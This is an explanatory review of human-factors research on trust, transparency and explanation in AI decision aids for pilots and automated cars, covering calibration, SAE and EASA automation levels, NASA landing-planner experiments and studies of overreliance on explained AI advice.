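# Explanations and trust between people and AI in aircraft and automated cars

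## Teams, trust and explanations: the basic ideas

Pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers increasingly work with software that recommends actions or carries them out. The *operator*, the person responsible for the task, must decide when to rely on the software and when to overrule it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, began studying this question decades before today's AI, and much of their vocabulary is still in use.

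Suppose an airliner is over the ocean when a passenger collapses. A planning aid in the cockpit proposes diverting to an airport that is neither the nearest nor the one the captain had in mind. She can accept the proposal, reject it, or look up the weather and the runway length before she decides. Checking advice against other evidence before acting on it is called *verification*. Now suppose a car is steering itself and holding its speed on a clear road when it brakes. The driver sees nothing in front of him and has perhaps a second to decide whether to let the car slow down or press the accelerator.

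In each case the machine may have detected something the person missed, such as a closed runway or a cyclist behind a parked van, or it may be wrong. The captain has several minutes to find out which, but the driver has to act before working it out.

### What makes a team rather than a tool

A *human-AI team* consists of one or more people and an AI system that depend on each other to do a shared task. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), which a committee of American researchers wrote with military operations in mind, uses a very similar definition. In its example, an infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are tools rather than teammates because they do not depend on the soldier. People who each report separately to an officer and receive separate orders are not a team either.

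The National Academies committee illustrates the division of roles with a crew in which one member flies the aircraft and another navigates. The pilot needs a heading from the navigator, and the navigator's plan is useless unless the pilot follows it. The members also need compatible goals. The committee asks only that their goals not conflict, and it concedes that it is unclear what goal alignment really means. In the diversion example, an aid designed to give weight to fuel and onward connections will rank airports differently from a captain who wants to get her passenger to hospital, even if neither makes a mistake. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments, includes shared goals, divided responsibilities and continuing negotiation in its definition of such teams.

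*Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) cites four commitments that earlier researchers proposed for this kind of joint work: agreeing to act as a team, acting in ways other members can predict, being open to direction, and maintaining common ground. The National Academies committee describes an experiment from the late 2010s in which prediction failed. A program was one of three crew members controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages in restricted everyday language, but it did not anticipate what its human crewmates would need to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. The people gradually adopted the program's habits, and coordination broke down across the whole crew.

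The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objected to the word *teammate* in 2021 because it implies more than designers can deliver. He prefers terms such as *supertool*, which make clear that the person is in charge. The committee answered that soldiers have long worked in teams with dogs without anyone supposing that the members are equals or alike, and that the metaphor directs designers to what a good team member must know and do. It also admitted that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of that. By the committee's test, the captain's planning aid comes close to being a team member if it revises its proposal when she enters the patient's condition. A brake that activates once and then goes silent is closer to the helmet. With either system, the operator has to decide how far to rely on it.

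### Trust, and what people do about it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the field's usual definition of trust, which is the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. If the captain could easily see that the proposed airport was the best one, or if the choice did not matter, trust would be irrelevant.

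Lee and See deliberately define trust as an attitude, because other writers had defined it as an intention (a willingness to be vulnerable) or a behaviour. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, trust is the attitude and *reliance* is the behaviour, which means following the system's advice or leaving it in control. Other factors also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence matters too. A driver who doubts the car, but doubts his own ability more, will probably leave the car in control.

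Questionnaires and records of behaviour therefore measure different things. Lee and See report a 1993 study in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman compared people who scored high and low on a scale of complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and the low scorers 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name suggests. The scale measures a general disposition rather than trust in one particular system, so trust may still guide behaviour, but the result makes it risky to infer carelessness from a questionnaire.

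Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that researchers commonly treat well-matched trust and appropriate reliance as distinct concepts but measure both in much the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow the AI's predictions. This count cannot distinguish a captain who accepts the AI's choice of airport because she trusts it from one who had already picked that airport herself.

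*Overreliance* is following a system when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. Older terms for these are misuse and disuse. Lee and See use the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of overreliance. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not intervene as the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Their example of underreliance comes from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the possible benefit.

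Lee and See write that trust rests on information about a system's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably it does it. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it for that. The captain might know that the aid has a good record, that it weighs weather against flying time, and that its makers intended it for medical diversions as well as engine failures. People also infer one kind of information from another, which can mislead them. A driver who has watched his car brake well for other cars may conclude that it detects cyclists equally well. Explanations mostly provide information about process, while testing and experience mostly provide information about performance, so part of the argument over how AI should earn trust is about which of these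 an operator can use.

### Transparency during the task, explanation after it

The captain needs a picture of the flight, known technically as *situation awareness*, to judge any proposal. The National Academies committee takes its definition from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, who in 1988 described three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. On the road, this might mean seeing brake lights, realizing that the lane ahead is closing, and expecting the traffic to merge. Once software shares the work, it becomes part of the situation too, so the driver also needs to know which mode the car is in and what it is about to do.

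In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley uses this idea to separate transparency from explanation. *Transparency* means showing the operator, during the task, what a system is doing, why, and what it expects next, so that the operator stays aware of the present and the near future. An *explanation* gives the reason for a system's action or advice, and in Endsley's account it mainly concerns past events. It is mainly used to improve the operator's mental model, which is their lasting understanding of how the system works.

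When the dashboard outlines a cyclist as the car brakes, it provides transparency, which the driver can use at once. A message after the trip that the car mistook a metal plate for an obstacle is an explanation. It comes too late for that stop but may prepare the driver for the next metal plate. The National Academies committee draws the same distinction and adds that people under high workload generally cannot take in an extensive explanation, so it has to wait for a quieter moment, such as the review after a mission.

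The line is less clean than the two words suggest. A display can include a reason, and the committee allows for explanations that arrive together with a recommendation, before anyone has acted on it. The captain's case is like that. A note that fog has closed the nearest airport gives a reason, and it reaches her while she is still deciding. (Designers often sort the contents of such displays by a three-level model that follows Endsley's levels of awareness.)

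*Explainability* is a system's capacity to give reasons that its users can understand and use. Kong and colleagues separate it from the explanation itself and from the interface that fits the explanation to a person and a task. They also divide the work between algorithm researchers on one side and designers and cognitive scientists on the other. Success in one part of the work does not guarantee success in the other. For example, an accurate list of the weights that a braking system gave to each sensor might help an engineer but would not help the driver. The National Academies committee also worried about systems that keep learning, because they can change after the operator has formed a mental model of how they behave, making that model misleading.

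### Calibration, with an example

*Trust calibration* is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Trust has to match the system's capabilities case by case as well as overall, since a person's trust can be right on average but wrong in many individual cases.

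Imagine an aid whose advice is right in 80 of 100 cases. Two operators each follow it 80 times and reject it 20 times. When they reject it, each makes a good decision 70% of the time.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice | 78 | 64 |
| Follows wrong advice (overreliance) | 2 | 16 |
| Rejects right advice (underreliance) | 2 | 16 |
| Rejects wrong advice | 18 | 4 |
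| Correct decisions among the 20 rejections | 14 | 14 |
| **Correct decisions in all** | **92** | **78** |

Both operators follow the aid 80% of the time, which matches its reliability, but only the first distinguishes right advice from wrong. The first operator follows 97.5% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong advice. The second follows 80% of the right advice (64 of 80) and 80% of the wrong advice (16 of 20), as someone choosing at random would. Following the aid every time would have raised the second operator's score from 78 to 80. Average reliance alone would make both operators look well calibrated. Signal-detection measures quantify how well each one separates right advice from wrong.

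The example assumes that a case can have more than one acceptable answer. Otherwise the second operator could not turn down 16 good recommendations and still decide well in 14 of 20 rejections. Diversions often meet this condition, since two airports may both be suitable. Where only one answer is right, every rejection of right advice is an error, and the second operator could make at most 68 good decisions.

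The second operator's trust lacks what Lee and See call *resolution* and *specificity*. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular functions (functional specificity) and changes with circumstances from moment to moment (temporal specificity). A driver with high specificity might trust his car's lane-keeping on a dry motorway and distrust it on a wet road with worn markings. A driver with low specificity trusts the car as a whole, regardless of the function or the conditions.

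Statisticians use the word "calibration" in a different sense, which is easy to confuse with this one. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, define a predictor as calibrated if the confidence it assigns to an answer equals the average probability of that answer within some group of cases. How useful that confidence is depends on how finely the cases are grouped. The aid in the example could print "80% confident" beside every recommendation and be correct over the whole set of 100, but this would not help the operator find the 20 bad ones.

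Good discrimination by the operator does not guarantee a good result. The National Academies committee cites several studies in which calibrated trust did not by itself lead to superior performance. It also cites Chiou and Lee's (2021) explanation that calibration makes no difference if the person and the automation do well and badly on the same cases. The first operator, for example, gains little from spotting 18 wrong recommendations if the operator's own answers would be wrong in those same 18 cases. The total then falls to 80 at best, no better than obeying every time. Chiou and Lee add that it can be sensible to rely on a system that performs worse than the person would, if this frees the person for something more important. A captain with a sick passenger and bad weather ahead may have good reason to let the aid handle the routine calculations.

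Benk and Sokol object more fundamentally that calibration makes sense only for problems whose options, outcomes and goals people can list in advance. We can say that 80 recommendations were right only if somebody knows the right answers. In an open-ended problem, the hard part is working out what the choice is about, and the AI may change the person's goals along the way. Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined decisions and do not claim that trust is irrelevant. Much of flying and driving seems to be well defined. For example, whether a cyclist was there has a definite answer. The diversion is only partly well defined, because runway length and fuel are matters of fact, but the captain has to decide for herself how much extra flying time a better hospital is worth.

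### Who watches the road

How much this matters to a driver depends on what the driver still has to do. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that most discussions of automated cars refer to, sorts vehicles into six levels by how much of the driving task the system performs on a sustained basis. It covers only road vehicles, so the cockpit and control-room columns below are loose analogies.

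| Level | Who watches the road | In a cockpit | In a control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver, perhaps with warnings | Pilot flies by hand | Operator runs the plant by hand, with alarms |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver; car steers or controls speed | Pilot steers, automation sets thrust | Operator works with one automatic control |
| 2: partial | Driver; car steers and controls speed | Pilot monitors the autopilot | Operator monitors several automatic controls |
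| 3: conditional | Car, until it asks the driver to take over | Pilot does other work until the system calls | Operator does other work until an alarm sounds |
| 4: high | Car, within set conditions | Aircraft flies set routes with no pilot on watch | Plant runs unattended within set limits |
| 5: full | Car, on any road a person could drive | Aircraft flies any route with no pilot on watch | Plant runs unattended in all conditions |

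The important division is between levels 2 and 3. According to SAE International, the system performs the complete driving task from level 3 upward. At level 3, a person must still be ready to resume driving when the car issues a *takeover request*, which level 4 does not require. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) reports that when SAE and the International Organization for Standardization revised the standard in 2021, the main change was clearer language on the difference between levels 3 and 4. The revision also added terms for people who support a vehicle from a distance.

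The driver whose car braked on a clear road was using level 2 automation. The car was steering and holding its speed, but he had to watch the road and decide whether to overrule the brake. If he had been steering and controlling the speed himself when an emergency brake cut in, the car would have been at level 0, because SAE International does not count momentary interventions by safety systems as driving automation. At level 4 he would be a passenger and would not have to decide whether the car was right to stop, though he might still want to know why it had.

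## The view that an AI team member must show its reasoning

Airline pilots were confused by their automation long before drivers had any. Most of the confusion was about the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along its programmed route and controls its climb, descent and speed. Pilots asked three questions about it: what is it doing now, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, take these questions from a 1996 report that Kathy Abbott and colleagues wrote for the US Federal Aviation Administration. They write that training had solved only part of the problem, because learning such a complex system takes more time and effort than crews can give it.

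Many people who study human-AI teams conclude that the display should answer the three questions during the flight. They base this on how human crews work. A first officer who changed heading without saying anything would have to explain why, and a captain who never got an explanation would stop delegating.

On this view, the captain with the sick passenger needs to see the aid's reasoning because she is responsible for the diversion and has to accept or reject the airport it recommends. She can learn from the aid's record how often it is right, but she needs to know whether it is right tonight. If she can see what went into the recommendation, she may notice that the aid took no account of the patient, or that it used a fog report she had missed. In Lee and See's terms, the view bases trust on process more than on performance. If it is correct, operators who are given reasons should follow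 more of the good advice and less of the bad, which experiments can test.

### Requirements for a machine team player

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues listed what software would need to meet the four commitments of joint work described earlier. It would need a usable model of its partners' intentions. It would have to make its own status and intentions obvious and notice its partners' signals about theirs. It would also have to support negotiation when goals changed, direct people's attention without constantly interrupting them, and save more effort than coordination required.

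A machine that shows its reasoning meets only part of this list, and other parts limit how much it should show. An aid that explained every change of heading would reveal its intentions but waste the crew's attention. Klein and colleagues also noted that the more a machine adapts to circumstances, the harder it is for its partners to predict.

In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory gave designers a simpler scheme, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues summarize it in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*: level 1 covers what the machine is doing or trying to do, level 2 covers why, and level 3 covers what the operator should expect next. These levels match the pilots' three questions almost word for word.

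The captain's diversion illustrates all three levels. At level 1, the display shows the proposed airport, the runway, the type of approach and the distance, say 140 nautical miles. The captain could act on this information, but she couldn't judge the proposal from it. At level 2, the display also shows that fog has closed the nearest airport, that the crosswind at the one she had in mind exceeds the aircraft's limit, and that the proposed runway is long, dry and nearly calm. She can check each statement against the weather reports. At level 3, it adds the expected landing time and a 90% chance of landing at the first attempt, which she can use to decide how firmly to plan on landing there and whether to keep an alternative ready.

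Chen and colleagues allowed for displays that leave out some levels. Sadler and colleagues explain that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its likely result, and that reading the reasons could delay the decision too long. The researchers most closely associated with transparency therefore accepted from the start that showing the reasons might sometimes do harm.

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory had drawn another distinction in 2013. Everything on the captain's display so far is what he calls *robot-to-human* transparency, which is information about how the machine represents the world and its task. *Robot-of-human* transparency is information about what the machine has registered about the person, such as their state, preferences and goals. For example, the captain's display might include the line "medical emergency: not entered". From that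 line she would know at once that the aid had ranked the airports without taking hospitals into account, which she could not learn from a list of crosswinds and runway lengths.

### Two experiments with a landing planner

NASA developed its Emergency Landing Planner for pilots of damaged aircraft. The program looks for routes to nearby runways, estimates the risk of each flight, approach and landing, and ranks the options. Its designers had good reason to display those estimates because many pilots in an earlier NASA trial preferred long runways to shorter ones with better weather and wind. Ho and colleagues report that pilots who made this mistake tended to crash fatally in the simulator. They suspected that the pilots would have chosen differently had they known the risk.

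Ho and colleagues recruited 12 commercial pilots, each with more than 5,000 flying hours, for their own experiment, which the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored. The pilots worked through six diversions near Denver on linked PowerPoint slides, without a time limit. For each diversion, they rated the safety of five possible landings and then ranked them. In the control condition, they saw the weather, the runway data and the airport's facilities, without the planner's evaluation. In another condition, they also saw the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt. In the fullest condition, they saw reasons as well, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing.

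Trust rose from condition to condition, but only the difference between no evaluation and full reasons was significant. All 12 pilots said they preferred having the reasons. One said they "helped me catch something that I would have otherwise missed". However, the pilots' ratings of the planner's transparency did not differ significantly between conditions. Ho and colleagues attribute this to asking for the ratings after each condition instead of at the end.

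The pilots' safety ratings also came closer to the planner's as the display showed more information, but much of this increase in agreement may simply mean that pilots who could see the planner's rating gave a similar one. The planner's percentages were colour-coded in five categories from "excellent" to "unacceptable", and the pilots had to rate the landings in the same five categories. In the control condition, they could not see the planner's ratings at all.

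In three of the six scenarios, the pilots had a relevant fact that the planner did not, such as a passenger's medical emergency or a shattered windshield. The planner therefore gave poor recommendations, and a well-calibrated pilot should have departed from them. Ho and colleagues measured how closely each pilot's ranking matched the planner's, with 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. The match rose from 0.50 with no evaluation to 0.75 with reasons when both had the same facts, as the view predicts, but it also rose from 0.20 to 0.42 when the planner lacked a fact.

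Neither increase was statistically significant, and each of these figures rests on about a dozen rankings. Ho and colleagues suggest that the mix of scenarios may explain the rise in the bad cases, or that the explanations may have been too convincing and made pilots agree when they should have objected. The pilots also agreed less with one another in those cases. The match between individual rankings and the group's typical ranking fell from 0.72 with no evaluation to 0.48 with reasons. Some pilots may have followed the planner while others relied on the information it lacked. A pilot cannot tell from an accurate account of crosswind and runway length that the calculation omits the medical emergency, but could tell from a line of what Lyons calls robot-of-human information.

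NASA then built the planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a tool for a ground operator who would help airliners flying with reduced crews. Sadler and colleagues tested it in 2016 in a far more realistic simulation. Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 hours, played the operator. Each diverted 36 aircraft under time pressure, six in each of six scenarios. The display showed a recommendation alone, a recommendation with the chance of landing at the first attempt, or a recommendation with both that chance and the reasons behind it. For half the aircraft, the best available landing had at least an 80% chance of success, and for the other half it had a 40% to 65% chance.

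Trust again rose and was highest with reasons. Verification fell. With a recommendation alone, the pilots opened the airport weather or the approach chart in 62–65% of cases, and with the probability, or the probability and reasons, in 28–44%. Sadler and colleagues counted separately how often pilots looked at other airports, and how many of them took every recommendation:

| | Recommendation alone | With probability | With probability and reasons |
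|---|---|---|---|
| Looked at other airports, low-risk aircraft | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| Looked at other airports, high-risk aircraft | 73% | 76% | 78% |
| Pilots (of 12) who took every recommendation, low-risk aircraft | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Pilots (of 12) who took every recommendation, high-risk aircraft | 5 | 6 | 2 |

The probability accounts for nearly all of the change in checking. Once the pilots had it, adding reasons made no significant difference to how often they verified the recommendation or explored alternatives. In Chen's terms, the probability belongs to level 3 and the reasons to level 2. Pilots who saw a probability without reasons therefore had the "what" and the "what next" without the "why", and they behaved much like pilots who had all three. Reasons seem to have improved what the pilots said about the planner more than they changed how the pilots used it. With 12 participants,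 the study could have missed a modest effect on behaviour, but not a large one.

In the abstract, Sadler and colleagues list higher agreement with the planner among the results of greater transparency, but they found no significant effect of transparency on agreement when they tested for it. Risk did have a significant effect, with pilots accepting 79–95% of the recommendations for low-risk aircraft and 73–86% for high-risk aircraft. Seeing reasons may have made pilots more willing to depart from a risky recommendation, since the last row of the table shows that only two of the 12 accepted every one, but no test supports reading much into this.

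The experiment also cannot show whether trust became better calibrated. The recommended landing always had the lowest risk by the planner's own estimate, so by that standard the pilots had no wrong advice to reject, and skipping a check saved time and did no harm. Skipped checks would matter with the captain's aid from the earlier example, which gives bad advice in 20 cases out of 100. If checking always exposed bad advice, and the pilots checked good and bad advice equally often, they would catch 12 or 13 of the 20 at the checking rate for a recommendation alone, but only between 6 and 9 at the rates for the fuller displays.

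Pilots could avoid that loss if the display directed their checks towards the planner's bad recommendations. A probability of landing does not do this, because it measures how risky an option is, not whether the planner has made an error. An airport with a 45% chance of a first-time landing may still be the right choice if every other airport is worse. In the simulation, a low probability reasonably led pilots to look for better options, although by the planner's reckoning none existed. Sadler and colleagues noted that pilots, oddly, believed the planner's estimate of the risk but not that it had found the best airport.

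The interviews suggest that the planner's reasons had not shown pilots how it chose. One pilot proposed improving it with a decision method that was effectively the one it already used. Many also wanted the local weather reports always displayed so that they would not have to search through menus. This was an early sign of the preference for continuous support that later studies examined.

Both planners date from before 2025 and computed their risk estimates by methods that engineers had designed. Software could turn those estimates directly into sentences about crosswind or visibility. A neural network that has learned from data has no such ready-made list of reasons, and European regulators are now looking at machine learning.

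### How EASA turns the view into requirements

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing this view into guidance. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) sorts applications into levels by how much authority the machine has. These levels are unrelated to SAE International's levels for cars.

| EASA level | Who decides and acts | What the operator needs to be told |
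|---|---|---|
| 1A: augmentation | Operator does both, with better information | Nothing beyond existing cockpit design rules |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | Operator does both, with advice from the system | Enough explanation to use the advice in deciding |
| 2A: cooperation | System may decide and act within a fixed division of tasks; operator can override | Feedback on its decisions and actions, with explanations brief enough to absorb |
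| 2B: collaboration | As in 2A, but the division of tasks can change during the work | Continuing two-way communication about goals and the situation |
| 3A: supervised advanced automation | System does both; a person safeguards it | Outside the scope of Issue 02 |
| 3B: unsupervised advanced automation | System does both without supervision | Outside the scope of Issue 02 |

The captain's aid belongs at level 1B, where EASA's special explainability guidance begins. EASA gives a diversion assistant as an example of this level. An improved traffic display at level 1A changes little about how a crew works, in the agency's view, but when a system proposes a decision, the crew needs some basis for judging it.

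Beyond the usual definition of explainability, EASA also requires the information to be reliable, suitably detailed and given at a suitable time. The agency says developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators need details of the model's inner workings, which its guidance calls development and post-operations explainability. It says pilots and controllers need *operational explainability*, an explanation they can use on the job.

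EASA proposes five attributes that would let an applicant demonstrate operational explainability: understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. For the captain's aid, the fog note would have to use terms she knows, bear on the choice of airport, leave out the arithmetic, arrive before she commits to a runway, and be correct. These attributes describe the information and its delivery, so a designer could satisfy all five and still not know whether pilots reject more bad advice as a result. The pilots in Ho and colleagues' study had intelligible, relevant statements about the runways, but the planner still lacked information about the patient.

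EASA wants explanations mostly to raise trust. It argues that as machines gain authority, operators will know less about the logic behind the machines' decisions, and may lose trust in them or never develop it. In its concept paper, the agency concedes that explanation is one of many contributors to trust. Others include the operator's training and experience, the system's predictability, and the assurance process behind it, so certification is also a reason for trust. The agency adds that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust in the system. That is true, but such a warning may be the most valuable explanation a pilot gets, because it lowers trust at the right moment. More recently, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust AI outputs too much as well as too little.

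None of this was binding aviation law in September 2026. The concept paper presents its contents as objectives that anticipate future rules, though applicants can use them to prepare for approval. The formal process began on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a draft that the agency issues for comment before changing its rules. EASA presents the notice as aviation's response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The consultation was to run for three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The notice covers levels 1 and 2 and includes guidance on human factors. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation. The agency's September 2026 list of recent work still describes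 the first notice as a proposal and does not include the second.

On human factors, the notice follows the concept paper. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press account, EASA says that operational explainability and human-centred design should ensure that operators understand a system's limitations and can intervene safely. The emphasis on limitations matters, given what the 2014 planner lacked. The notice would also forbid certified systems from learning in service. Engineers would retrain them offline and introduce each new version through a controlled change. This would address part of the National Academies committee's worry about systems that gradually stop matching the operator's mental model. It would also put predictability ahead of adaptability, two goals that Klein and colleagues saw as conflicting.

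In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and asked for comments by 12 August. The draft adds level 3, where the human may be remote or absent, and further techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EASA still called it a proposed issue in its September 2026 paper. In that paper, the agency describes the explainability requirement flexibly, as information about a system's function, limitations, assumptions and outputs at a level that fits the situation. It also tells authorities that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask applicants whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong.

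Explainability is likely to matter first at level 1B. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 system before 2035. If he is right, the requirement will apply for years mainly to aids like the captain's, which advise her but leave the decision to her.

### Whether "teammate" is the right word

Much of the requirement's appeal comes from thinking of the person and the AI as a crew, which critics consider misleading. Ben Shneiderman argues for *supertool* over *teammate* on grounds of responsibility as well as capability. Human teammates share the blame when a joint decision goes wrong, but only the operator, the airline and the manufacturer can be held responsible for what a program does. A captain who thinks of the aid as a colleague may come to feel that it was partly responsible for the decision to divert,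 and the manufacturer may be glad not to correct her.

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass had criticized the teammate metaphor for a different reason in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007). They argued that successful human teams depend on members with humanlike mental models and a sense of self. Because robots have neither, they may prove untrustworthy, and people may reject them from the team. Groom and Nass recommended that designers look for other ways to organize joint work between people and robots. They worried that people who think of a robot as a teammate will expect a kind of partner it cannot be and will be disappointed. Shneiderman, by contrast, worries that people will accept the machine as a partner and forget who is in charge.

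The National Academies committee's comparison with military dogs answers part of both objections. A dog lacks a human mental model, yet handlers work with it successfully, and the handler is held responsible for the mission rather than the dog. But Shneiderman's worry is partly about how the word affects the people who use it, and the comparison doesn't resolve that. Handlers are unlikely to mistake a dog for a fellow officer, but people can more easily make that mistake with an aid that explains itself in fluent sentences.

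EASA tries to keep the idea of teamwork while assigning responsibility by rule. At levels 1 and 2 the operator remains accountable throughout, and at level 2 the operator must be able to oversee and override the system at any time. According to the concept paper, only level 3 will require new thinking about who is responsible for what. EASA also notes that AI systems have a representation of the situation but no awareness of it, and that it uses the term "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading. The 2024 paper called level 2 "human-AI teaming", while EASA's 2026 conference paper calls it "human-AI cooperation or collaboration" without giving a reason for the change.

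The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a firmer line. It told Halldale that humans must remain the "sole decision-making authority", and it cautioned against rules that could seem to grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. That position would rule out much of level 2. Yet the association also demands transparent, explainable systems and considers "black boxes" unsuitable for such work. So the case for showing reasons does not depend on whether the machine is called a teammate or a supertool, because someone who must answer for a decision needs to know what went into it.

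In the 2016 simulation experiment, pilots who saw more of the planner's evaluation checked the weather themselves less often. This finding is harder to dismiss because a captain who accepts a diversion is responsible for it whether or not she checked.

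## The view that explanations increase reliance without improving judgement

The pilots who checked less in the 2016 simulation may have had good reason to, but people may also stop checking simply because figures and reasons make a system look competent. Many researchers who study AI advice in the laboratory suspect that this is common. They argue that explanations make people follow an AI more often, whether it is right or wrong, and leave them no better at telling which it is.

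If this view is right, a captain who reads that fog has closed the nearest airport becomes more willing to accept a diversion, but she would be almost as willing if the fog report were six hours old.

### How an explanation becomes a sign of competence

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, give the clearest account of how explanations can increase reliance without improving judgement. They think that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and act on that, because checking each piece of advice takes effort, which people tend to avoid. The presence of an explanation improves this impression, whatever its content. Designers of explainable systems usually assume instead that people will read each explanation and use it to judge whether that particular advice rests on faulty reasoning.

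Relying on an AI's advice without weighing it each time can be reasonable. Benk and Sokol note that whether to act on the advice is a decision about how to decide, and that people often settle such questions in advance to save effort later. A captain might make it her policy to accept the aid's proposals unless something looks odd. This policy works badly if the aid's explanations always look sound, because she then never sees a reason to reject a proposal.

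Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can produce plausible explanations of any length. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Mark Steyvers, Padhraic Smyth and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge how likely such a model's answers were to be correct. People tended to overestimate the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, reports that the study had 301 participants and that the longer explanations did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

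Steyvers and colleagues then reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence. People's estimates moved closer to the model's real accuracy, and they became better at spotting wrong answers. This fits the mechanism quite well, since people may still have been responding to tone more than to argument, but the tone now carried information about whether the answer was right.

### Two experiments on following wrong advice

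In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier experiments where explanations seemed to improve decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people working with the AI 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people copy it more will raise their score, so a higher score is poor evidence of better judgement.

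Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI did about equally well. Workers recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, sorted 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews into positive and negative, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. About 100 people worked in each condition. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI. For the LSAT questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument, adapted from a preparation book or written by one of the researchers. People earned more for correct answers, and the reviews carried a bonus that nobody could earn by copying the AI every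 time.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, which was also better than the AI scored alone. When they saw highlighted words as well, they scored 88%, which was not significantly different from 89%. On the other two tasks, explanations also produced no significant gain over the recommendation and confidence figure.

These averages combined effects in opposite directions. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. But on the book reviews, accuracy on the AI's mistakes was about 5% higher with explanations than with confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see those mistakes for themselves and learned to discount the AI.

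They also tried showing people the case for the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed less with the recommendations the AI was unsure about, but their final accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because it is easier to suspect an error than to find the right answer.

Comparing explanations with the AI's confidence figure alone is a demanding test, and a fair one for cockpits, because Sadler and colleagues' pilots also had a probability to use. Explanations did not make people more accurate at sorting beer reviews, but 70% of participants found the AI's help useful when it came with explanations written by a researcher, compared with 57% when it came with confidence alone.

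Buçinca and colleagues went on to test whether people do better when the software makes it harder to accept its advice quickly. Their 199 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI gave correct advice three times out of four. Whenever it was wrong, it had failed to recognize the high-carbohydrate ingredient and proposed replacing something harmless. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized, so anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have noticed that, say, the potatoes were missing.

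Few people did. When the AI was wrong about a meal, people working without it picked the right ingredient to remove 49% of the time. Those who saw the advice and explanation at once picked it only 8% of the time, and took the AI's wrong suggestion 64% of the time.

Three other designs delayed the AI's advice or made people ask for it. In one, people had to make their own decision before they saw the advice and could then revise it. In another, they saw the advice only if they asked for it, and in the last they had to wait 30 seconds. Taken together, these designs reduced the following of wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. They also raised correct choices from 8% to 27%, a large improvement but still well below the 49% people achieved without AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not particularly support making people decide first.

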